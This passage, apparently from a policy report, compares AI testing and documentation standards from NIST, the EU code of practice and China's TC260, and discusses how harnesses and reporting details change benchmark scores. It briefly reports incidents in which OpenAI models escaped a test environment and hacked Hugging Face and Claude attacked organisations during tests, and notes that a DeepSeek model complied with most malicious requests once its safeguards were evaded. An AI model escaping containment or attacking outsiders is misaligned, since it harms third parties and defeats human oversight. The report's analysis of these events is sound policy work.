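The Commission answered that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites the standard, so the rulings did not cover drafts or minutes. It also argued that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards, and that anyone who wanted to influence a text could comment during the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what, or who they work for, without permission.

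Confidentiality may help members to compromise, because they can give up a position without embarrassing their employer. But they have made the main choices by the time of the enquiry, and under the October 2025 shortcut a comment might not change the text. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission's president that important issues remained. In the letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she credited the Commission with clarifying its supervision of the committee and its efforts to include more groups. She also pointed out that the court had never decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

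On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply. The reform the Commission proposed in October would put new transparency duties on the standards bodies, but Parliament and the member states have yet to approve it.

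## How governments are writing AI evaluation and documentation rules

The European Commission left its harmonised standards to a committee, but it was more directly involved in the rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and agents. Government bodies in the United States and China have also drafted texts on testing or documenting AI. None of the three governments works entirely alone. The American drafts are meant for a private standards body, independent experts wrote the European text, and companies sit on the Chinese committee.

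### How NIST writes a "zero draft"

In March 2025 NIST, the US government's standards laboratory, began a pilot project to write "zero drafts". A zero draft is a fairly complete proposal for a standard, which a private standards body can then develop. NIST started the project because people who wanted AI standards kept making two requests. They needed the standards soon, and they wanted expertise from many people who do not normally join committees. These aims conflict, so NIST collects the wider views before the committee starts:

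1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which ones matter most.
2. It publishes an outline and takes comments, by email or at listening sessions that outside organisations host.
3. It writes a full draft and revises it after more comments.
4. It submits the result to INCITS/AI, the private committee that represents the United States in the ISO/IEC committee on AI.

NIST gives up control at the last step, after which the international committee may reject or rewrite its proposal. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, the project's first full draft, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) expect NIST to be "just one voice among many" at that stage. No one is obliged to follow a clause in a zero draft that says "shall", but a company that ignores one cannot truthfully claim to follow the document.

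It is too early to tell whether this saves time. The documentation draft took sixteen months from the start of the project, and the ISO/IEC comment periods and ballots are still to come. By the end of July 2026, NIST's other topic, testing, had only an outline. The project may widen participation more than it saves time, because anyone can email NIST without joining a committee or paying for travel.

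### A documentation template with one required field

The July 2026 draft covers documents that developers publish about their datasets and models. It has a template for each, divided into broad fields. An organisation can use the template as it stands or add a "profile", a set of extra rules for a particular setting. NIST supplies default profiles meant to suit most organisations. For models, the two levels compare as follows:

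| Field | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the model | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required in some cases |
| Design | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

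A developer may leave out a recommended field and still conform, so it could publish a single line, such as "Example-2, version 2.1, released by Example Ltd on 3 May 2026", and correctly claim to meet the base template. The default profile would also require a short description, a version number for the document itself and usually the licence, but not any mention of tests.

The draft is stricter about where information goes. If the company includes test results, they must appear under "Evaluation", and nothing irrelevant may appear there. This makes documents easier to search and compare, which is one of the draft's aims, but it is much less help to a reader who wants to know whether a model is dangerous.

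Amironesei and Dunietz explain that they made the base templates as flexible as possible because the templates have to work for every kind of AI, from large language models to small predictive models. Profiles can add requirements and make optional fields compulsory, but they can't make compulsory fields optional. A medical regulator or a hospital group could write a profile that requires test results, and a certification scheme could require everything a profile only recommends. Someone still has to write these stricter requirements, as in Bisconti and Galisai's plan for sector standards.

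The default profiles are stricter for datasets than for models. If someone has publicly traced harm to a dataset or a similar one, its provider must publish an analysis of the risks. For a model in the same situation, the analysis is only recommended. A dataset's provider must also describe how it checked the data's quality if the dataset has a defined purpose, but a model's provider may omit its evaluation altogether. The draft gives no reason for the difference. It also contains errors that a later version can easily fix. For example, the entry on a model's version is "conditionally required", but it gives the wrong numbers for the entries that set out the conditions.

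A larger gap, the omission of whole AI systems, is deliberate. The project originally considered documenting them, but NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) proposed to narrow the topic to datasets and models. The July draft keeps that limit because NIST found too little established practice to build on. The draft's definition of a model excludes the filters that many developers place between the model and the user, so conforming documentation could omit the combinations of model and other software that are most likely to cause trouble.

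CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the civil liberties group wanted NIST's draft to include more guidance on whole systems and clearer advice on what to document first. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked NIST to reconsider some entries because they could reveal sensitive information. The Chamber had a point, since public documents can help competitors and attackers as well as customers. In the draft, NIST tells developers to leave out private and proprietary information and expects them to give regulators and business partners more information than they publish.

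### An outline that leaves out the methods

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) is an outline from July 2025. It promises a general framework and relegates particular methods to an appendix, on the grounds that the field is changing too fast to standardise them. Much of it tries to settle vocabulary. Suppose a bank orders a chatbot to answer questions about mortgages:

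- *Evaluation* is any documented judgement of how far the chatbot meets a set of criteria.
- *Verification* checks whether it matches the specification that the bank gave the supplier.
- *Validation* checks whether it does what the bank actually needs.
- *Testing* is one method of evaluation, a strictly specified procedure that others can repeat, such as scoring the answers to 500 fixed questions.

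The chatbot could pass verification and fail validation if the specification forgot something that customers often ask about.

The outline acknowledges that replacing a broad idea with something easier to measure can make results more reliable but less informative. For instance, an evaluator could judge users' satisfaction from automated measurements or by surveying the users, which takes longer and gives less precise results. The outline adds that evaluators of systems built on large language models will often have to accept probabilities instead of certainty, and that their results may not hold for long.

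It is firmer about records, which should explain what evaluators could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and why they chose one objective over another. A developer could still ask two engineers to attack a model for an afternoon and call it red-teaming, but readers of the record would learn how limited the test was.

TechNet (2025), an American technology industry group, asked for more concrete help with using existing guides, including a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and banking guidance on managing the risks of models. This request suggests that industry does not always prefer vague standards. TechNet argued that people are more likely to adopt a standard that builds on tools they already use, but companies would also have to change less under such a standard.

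NIST's view of the science is not entirely consistent. Its March 2026 slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, listed testing methods and metrics among the topics that were urgent and ready for standardisation. Eight months earlier, the outline had called the field too unsettled for specific methods. NIST may have meant that some methods are ready, since the outline describes the testing of older, simpler kinds of machine learning as relatively mature. If so, a standard could set methods for those systems now and leave the rest open.

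### Organisations that design their own tests

In August 2026 NIST published another draft on testing, separate from the zero drafts. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) takes its name from the abbreviation for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". Like a decathlon, a TEVV-Athlon combines several events, but each organisation chooses its own. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages. An invented hotel chain that wants a booking assistant might go through them like this:

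1. *Articulate and organise.* The chain decides that its main worry is an assistant that promises refunds guests are not entitled to.
2. *Define and construct.* It chooses to measure the share of false statements about refunds, writes 200 questions and asks staff to play difficult guests.
3. *Apply and measure.* It runs both exercises, followed by a small trial with real guests.
4. *Synthesise and interrogate.* It compares the results, notices that nobody tried any language except English, and decides whether to launch.

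The framework does not list tests that every system must pass. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents this as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests, and Marks, a risk consultant, also welcomes it. In Marks's experience, companies often become good at proving they completed an assessment without finding out whether they assessed the right risk. The draft framework warns of Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target.

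This freedom suits the hotel chain, which has good reason to test properly because it would pay for mistaken refunds. It works less well for a developer testing whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people. The four stages would not stop that developer from choosing easy events, and two developers' results would be hard to compare. The framework is better understood as advice for organisations that want accurate results than as a safety standard for organisations that might prefer not to have them.

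### Pre-deployment tests as a source of methods

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of NIST, tests the most advanced models itself, under voluntary agreements with developers that let it examine models before release. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

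Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. Testing these versions shows what a model can do if someone gets round its safeguards, but finding out how hard the safeguards are to get round requires testing the version the public will use. A standard that only told developers to "test the model" would let them choose whichever version gave the more convenient result.

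CAISI also publishes work on methods, including NIST AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluating language models, and NIST AI 800-4, on monitoring AI after release. AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis. This choice affects what a score means. For example, a language model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly scores exactly 90 per cent on those questions, but if they are a random sample of a much larger set, its score on the whole set could plausibly be between about 84 and 96 per cent.

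This experience could give standards writers methods that somebody has already tried on real models, similar to the "running code" that internet engineers demanded. However, CAISI concentrates on national security, especially cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and can test in classified settings, so committee members may never see the details of some of its best methods. CAISI also depends on the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests, because the agreements are voluntary.

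### Who wrote the European code

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Act doesn't explain in detail how providers should meet these requirements.

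A code of practice fills the gap until harmonised standards exist. Independent experts prepared the code in consultation with many interested groups, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025 (Arab 48, 2026). The Commission had appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting. Around a thousand participants could comment on three drafts but had no vote on the final text, which the Commission and the member states then judged adequate. Although officials did not write the code, the process was therefore closer to regulator-led rulemaking than to the work of a consensus body.

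The code is voluntary, but most major AI companies signed it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Microsoft also signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### What the code fixes

The chapter on transparency includes a Model Documentation Form, where providers give details of a model's design, training data, computing power and energy use. The form shows which entries are for the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises these models), national authorities or companies that build on the model. Some entries must be quite exact. For example, providers have to record the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) to at least two significant figures.

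NIST's template lets a developer omit all of this, but it is meant for public documentation, while most of what goes on the European form stays confidential. A government can reasonably demand more detail when competitors and criminals won't see it, though outside researchers then can't check it.

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and is mainly a process standard. A provider writes a safety framework, identifies risks, tests for them, decides whether they are acceptable, and reports its reasoning to the AI Office. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Deadlines for a first report on a serious incident range from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health.

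But the provider sets its own risk levels and decides which to accept, as long as it justifies them. ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies similar freedom, but here a regulator reads the justification and can reject it.

The clause on outside testing became more specific during drafting. The first draft, in November 2024, called for sufficient independent testing before release but said little about when it was necessary or who should do it. The third draft, in March 2025, made outside assessment the normal rule, with exceptions. The final code keeps the rule and spells out the exceptions. A provider can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked early and found nobody qualified. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search.

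The clause on outside evaluators became more detailed even as the code as a whole shrank from eighteen commitments in the third draft to twelve in the final version. The added detail covers when a provider needs outside evaluators and how hard it must look for them, but not what result should stop a release.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained the power to compel cooperation on 2 August 2026. It still prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". If talks fail, it can demand information, examine a model itself, order changes, impose fines or have a model withdrawn. It also has more expert help than the Commission had when reviewing the drafts on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency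 requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and new channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. One, on safety, security and outside evaluations, went to companies that the Commission did not name. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined the informal talks. The second set shows an advantage of a simple, public duty, since anyone can see that a summary is missing, while an inspector has to read a risk assessment and argue that it is inadequate.

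The requests also suggest that the AI Office now judges providers against the voluntary code. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects them to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. A company may refuse to sign, but it will probably have to explain how its own approach achieves the same thing.

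In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office was investigating and that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached. The Act exempts some research before a product goes on sale, and the models were still being tested, but the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks can cover a model's development.

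KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the Commission received replies from the two companies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in early December, reports that people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, but it had not fined either company.

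Both companies had signed the code, but the incidents don't prove that it failed, since no set of rules prevents every accident. They do point to a gap in NIST's outline on testing, which doesn't cover protecting outsiders from the test itself. KultureGeek attributes Anthropic's incidents to a testing partner's configuration mistake, which gave Claude real internet access. A short, exact rule to check that the test environment is isolated before each run might have caught that mistake without restricting the choice of tests. It might not have stopped OpenAI's models, which exploited a previously unknown flaw in the company's own software.

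### China's numerical minimums

China's rules contain far more numbers. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, if the service could influence public opinion. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which explains what the assessment should contain. Its main figures are:

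| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| List of keywords for finding forbidden content | At least 10,000 |
| Question bank for testing the model's answers | At least 2,000, covering 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 500 |
| Acceptable answers, in a sample of at least 1,000 | At least 90 per cent |
| Refusals of forbidden questions, in a sample of at least 300 | At least 95 per cent |
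| Refusals of permitted questions, in a sample of at least 300 | At most 5 per cent |
| Acceptable training data, in a manual sample of at least 4,000 items | At least 96 per cent |

The limit on refusing permitted questions is sensible, because a model could otherwise pass by refusing nearly everything. The keyword figure is easier to criticise as over-specification, because the size of the list matters less than how much forbidden content the developer finds. A developer with a short list and an excellent automatic classifier might find more than one that padded its list to 10,000 words.

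The document leaves a surprising amount of the test unspecified. Each provider builds its own question bank, so two models that both score 90 per cent may have faced questions of very different difficulty, and precise pass marks can give a false impression of a common standard. The regulator reduces this problem by also testing models itself, but its process is not transparent. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that one company had failed without a clear explanation and had to consult its peers and guess what to change.

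The figures also measure more than safety. Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "core socialist values", including content that threatens the state or its image. Others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers. The document briefly tells providers to watch for longer-term dangers, such as models that copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but sets no pass mark for them.

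There is little public evidence of what the minimums have achieved. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services, which shows that companies can meet its demands but not that their models are safer. In September 2025 CAISI reported that, when a common technique for evading safeguards was used, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. That result isn't conclusive, because CAISI tested downloaded copies, while China's rules apply to the public service, which can have extra filters. CAISI is also not a neutral judge, since its job, according to the American slides, includes assessing "adversary" AI. Still, a company subject to detailed content rules can evidently produce a model that is easy to misuse in ways those rules barely address.

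In 2025 China issued a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654, that builds on the TC260 document. It took effect that November.

### Why two of the three leave so much open

NIST lets each organisation choose its tests, and the European code lets each provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. Neither text fits the view that governments write too much detail. Only China's document fixes many pass marks, and even there the provider writes most of the questions.

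However, these are imperfect examples of governments writing standards. NIST has no power to enforce its drafts and plans to give two of them to a consensus body, so it has reason to avoid anything that body might reject. The European code needed signatures from the companies it covers. The Chinese regulator can keep a service off the market, so it needs the industry's agreement less.

The number of cases may also matter. Kaplow's argument about legal rules implies that writing detailed rules is worth the effort when officials must decide many similar cases. China's regulator has assessed hundreds of services, and fixed percentages make those assessments quicker. Few companies develop models with systemic risk, so the AI Office can study each company's reasoning. The Chinese regulator also behaves much like Diver's self-interested agency, which prefers rigid rules when it has to enforce them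 itself.

| Text | Who wrote it | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US documentation draft (July 2026) | NIST, with public comments | Names and order of fields; the model or dataset must be identifiable | Whether to publish anything on training or tests; whole systems | None; a proposal for a voluntary standard |
| US testing outline (July 2025) | NIST, with public comments | Vocabulary and topics the standard should cover | Methods and pass marks | None; an early step towards a voluntary standard |
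| TEVV-Athlon (August 2026) | NIST; comments until October 2026 | Four stages for designing an evaluation | Aims, tests and pass marks | None; draft guidance |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Independent experts chosen by the Commission, after consultation | Documentation form, four risks to consider, steps, reporting deadlines | Most test methods; acceptable level of risk | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance with binding duties |
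| China's basic security requirements (February 2024) | TC260, a national committee that includes companies | Sizes of keyword lists and question banks; pass and refusal rates | Most of the questions; tests for longer-term dangers | Not a law, but the basis for assessments that many public services need |

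## What tests of AI systems show about how much a standard should fix

Most AI standards now being written let developers choose their own test methods. Recent test results show how much that choice can change a score, and how quickly a standard that named one test would go out of date.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, and the organisation ARC Prize uses them to measure how well AI models cope with something new. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent. The same model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes ARC Prize's figures, including run costs of about $4,100 for the perfect score and $24,200 for the lower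 one.

The two runs used different "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the test and controls what information it keeps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. In the standard harness, every model uses the same minimal interface and must write visible notes about anything it needs to keep. The other harness uses features designed by the model's provider, which for OpenAI's models means keeping their hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarising long games instead of dropping the early moves. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the provider's features. With those features, it still scored 96.7 per cent when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none".

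OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it left out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

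A common test setup is better for ranking models, but it can greatly understate what a model does in the product people use. For a safety test, the higher score may matter more, since a criminal will use whatever setup works best. A standard that required only the common setup would therefore have been too rigid, while one that let developers choose a setup without describing it would have made scores impossible to compare. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them.

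It matters whether test scores are labelled with the harness that produced them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models were tested on different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

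### What a test report has to state

A standard can leave the choice of test open and still require developers to describe the test they chose. At a minimum, a reader needs to know:

- **Prompts and answer format.** Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from a virology test. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent when they had to pick one correct answer. When the test's makers later asked for every correct answer, on a slightly different set of questions, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 only 35. The easier format had hidden the newer model's progress.
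- **Tools and memory.** The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much these can matter.
- **Attempts.** A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65 per cent of the time. An attacker who can keep trying cares about the second figure.
- **Computing effort.** On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent at its "low" reasoning setting and 62.7 per cent at its highest.
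- **Safeguards.** A model that refuses to answer may look incapable. The report has to say which protections were active and whether the testers tried to get round them.
- **Grader.** If another AI model marks the answers, readers need to know which one, and how often it agrees with human experts.

The number of questions in a test is just as basic, but developers sometimes omit it. TNW, drawing on an investigation by Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra after publishing it. The stated hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that OpenAI's documentation did not give the number of items in the test. A difference between 4.2 and 3 per cent could easily be chance on a test of 500 questions, but would almost certainly be real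 on a test of 10,000.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. That is plausible, and some of the corrections favoured OpenAI's competitors, but this variation is also a reason to publish those details with the score. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, suggested that developers explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Such a rule would take very little effort to follow and would not restrict anyone's choice of test.

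### What "accurate enough" leaves open

Even with a complete report, the developer still decides what counts as a good result. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) identify four choices that a developer has to make before claiming the "appropriate" accuracy that the EU's AI Act requires. Their example is systems that look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

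The developer first has to choose what to measure. One skin cancer app has a claimed accuracy of 99.8 per cent. Melanoma is so rare that a program could score about as well on the general population by telling everyone they were healthy, but it would find no cases.

Most developers therefore use several measures, and then have to decide how to weigh them. A popular combined measure, the F1 score, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of warnings that are correct) and recall (the share of cancers the system finds). In an invented test with 100 melanomas, two systems could get the same F1 score with very different results:

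| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 60 | about 7 |
| Precision | 60% | 90% |
| F1 score | 0.72 | 0.72 |

System B misses four times as many cancers, but a report giving only the F1 score would not show this. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour publishing each measure separately.

The choice of test data can also mislead. If a clinic has several photographs of each patient, a developer who divides them at random may train the system on some of a patient's photographs and test it on others. The score is then a less reliable guide to how the system will perform on new patients, so it could be better to put all of a patient's photographs in either the training data or the test data. Balancing the test data by sex, age and ethnicity separately can still leave too few people in a combined group, such as black women.

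Finally, the developer has to set a pass mark. A system that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should probably do better than the dermatologist. A lower score might be good enough for a system that only helps a family doctor decide whom to refer.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that fixed measures and uniform thresholds cannot work for all the systems the Act covers. They expect the European standard on accuracy, still a draft when they wrote, to specify procedures and let developers choose the measures and thresholds. Their conclusion is convincing for a standard that has to cover medical devices, exam marking and policing, but less so for the sector standards that Bisconti and Galisai want. A standard for melanoma detectors could require separate figures for missed cancers and false alarms, and set a minimum for each intended use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that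 even specialised standards would go that far, because European standards bodies usually avoid difficult questions of value. That is a reason to expect committees not to set minimums, but it does not show that minimums would be harmful.

### A system that passed its own test

The AI Act lets developers assess their own compliance for most high-risk systems. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried out what this might involve, using software that recognises emotions from people's faces. The original software was part of an art installation whose film changed with the viewer's expression. The researchers rebuilt it, assessed it with a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, improved it and assessed it again.

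The first version of the system chose correctly among four emotions 54 per cent of the time. The researchers discovered only through closer testing that its confidence in its answers was about 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent it would have if it considered all four equally likely. The training data also had no labels for age, sex or race, so nobody could tell whether the system worked equally well across these groups. The questionnaire led the researchers to add these labels, which they had to estimate with other software, and to improve the data and the model.

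The new version scored 68 per cent, above the minimum of 60, and its confidence rose to 79 per cent. The researchers treated the higher confidence as an improvement, and it probably was. But if 79 per cent is an average over all answers, the system went from underconfident to overconfident. A standard that only required developers to "report confidence" would not reveal this. It would need to require them to compare the system's confidence with how often it is right.

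Accuracy was only 46 per cent for people over 70, compared with more than 68 per cent for every younger age group. The researchers could not find more pictures of older people, and decided that the gap was acceptable because older people were not the installation's main audience. They said the gap would have to be fixed before the system was used elsewhere. They examined only two of the questionnaire's six areas, reliability and fairness, and the system passed both.

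The researchers who carried out this study of the certification process had no product to sell and were open about the weaknesses. A company facing a deadline could make the same decisions with less justification. It could set a minimum it would easily meet, examine only the two easiest areas, and say that the group its system serves worst is outside the intended audience. Still, the questions exposed faults that the original documentation had obscured, and the researchers fixed several of them, so detailed questions can be useful even when a standard doesn't prescribe the answers.

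### How quickly a named test expires

A standard could avoid these problems by naming the test and the pass mark, but for advanced AI models, the test might be useless before the standard was published.

FrontierMath is a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. After fourteen months, the hardest tier could no longer distinguish between the best models.

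Tests of hacking ability have become outdated just as quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and lets models try to break in. A model first took over the institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest network in every completed run. The testers had turned the models' safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Without these details, which the institute disclosed, a reader could easily overestimate or underestimate the danger.

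The report on the hardest network came less than eight months after an AI system first beat the easy one. The comment period and ballots for an ISO/IEC standard alone take longer than that, and the first European standard for the AI Act took more than three years. If a committee had proposed Tier 4 as a measure of mathematical ability in July 2025, it could still be voting long after the best models had solved almost all the problems. Kaplow's argument about detailed rules also supports leaving such a test out of a standard, because few developers would have used it before it became outdated.

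A test that every new model beats can still be useful. Suppose a standard required extra protection for any model able to take over the institute's easy network. The rule would still correctly cover all the strongest models today, but it couldn't distinguish a model that can break into a small company from one that can break into a bank. An outdated test of safeguards is more dangerous, because unsafe models also pass once developers have trained them to refuse its particular questions.

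Some tests can stay useful much longer. A hospital could count missed melanomas the same way for decades, because a better detector doesn't make the old count meaningless. Tests of what the most advanced models can do become outdated fastest because those models are improving quickly.

### What developers disclose

If test questions change too fast to put in a standard, the form of the report may be easier to settle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an index that measures how much AI developers disclose, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its tests; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. Seven companies wrote reports for the project, and the researchers gathered the information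 on the other six.

The companies' average transparency score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. Most published some test results, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a high test score came from answers already in the training data.

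The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the decline in openness, because Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators and added new companies. But some of the decline was real. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that had not, which could mean the code helped or more open companies were more willing to sign. The index measures openness, not safety, so IBM's score of 95 does not show that its models are safer than other companies' models.

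The index used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, then changed them heavily. Those on computing power and training methods stayed largely the same. All seven on monitoring after release, including rewards for reporting flaws and the disclosure of incidents, belong to a new category, and another new indicator covers the protocols that AI agents use. This suggests that a standard could keep its core reporting fields for years but would need to add others as the technology changed.

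### STREAM

A narrower proposal, STREAM, covers reports of tests for chemical and biological dangers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

1. what danger the test relates to, and what result would be worrying;
2. how the testers built and graded it;
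3. which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards, and how they tried to get the best out of it;
4. the results, with their uncertainty;
5. how people or other models perform on the same test;
6. what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind.

McCaslin and colleagues define a minimum and a full standard for each criterion. At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives that depend, for example, on whether a person or a model does the grading. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. These criteria are far more specific about tests than NIST's documentation draft, which, for models, doesn't require any mention of tests.

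Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all worked on STREAM, then applied it to the reports on three leading models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven. For instance, none gave a sample test question or stated clearly what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

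All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies had not ignored it, but the gaps limited what readers could learn. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini did better than the experts on three of the six tests and about as well on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The original chart showed that Gemini was improving, but not that it had caught up with experts.

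Google DeepMind reported the uncertainty for its virology score but no human comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported a human comparison but no uncertainty. Each company could have improved its report by including what another had reported, which suggests that a shared list of fields would be fairly easy to adopt.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM assesses the report and not the test, so a developer could meet every criterion by clearly describing a bad test. STREAM also leaves out red-teaming and experiments that measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task, both of which may be more informative than a list of questions.

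### What can stay fixed

These studies suggest dividing an AI testing standard according to how fast its parts go out of date. The intervals below are rough estimates:

| Part of the standard | Example | When to revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Core reporting fields | Model version, tools, attempts, safeguards, grader | Every few years |
| Procedures | Test the version the public will use; keep each patient's photographs together | Every few years |
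| Test questions and methods of attack | Problems in mathematics; practice networks | Every few months |
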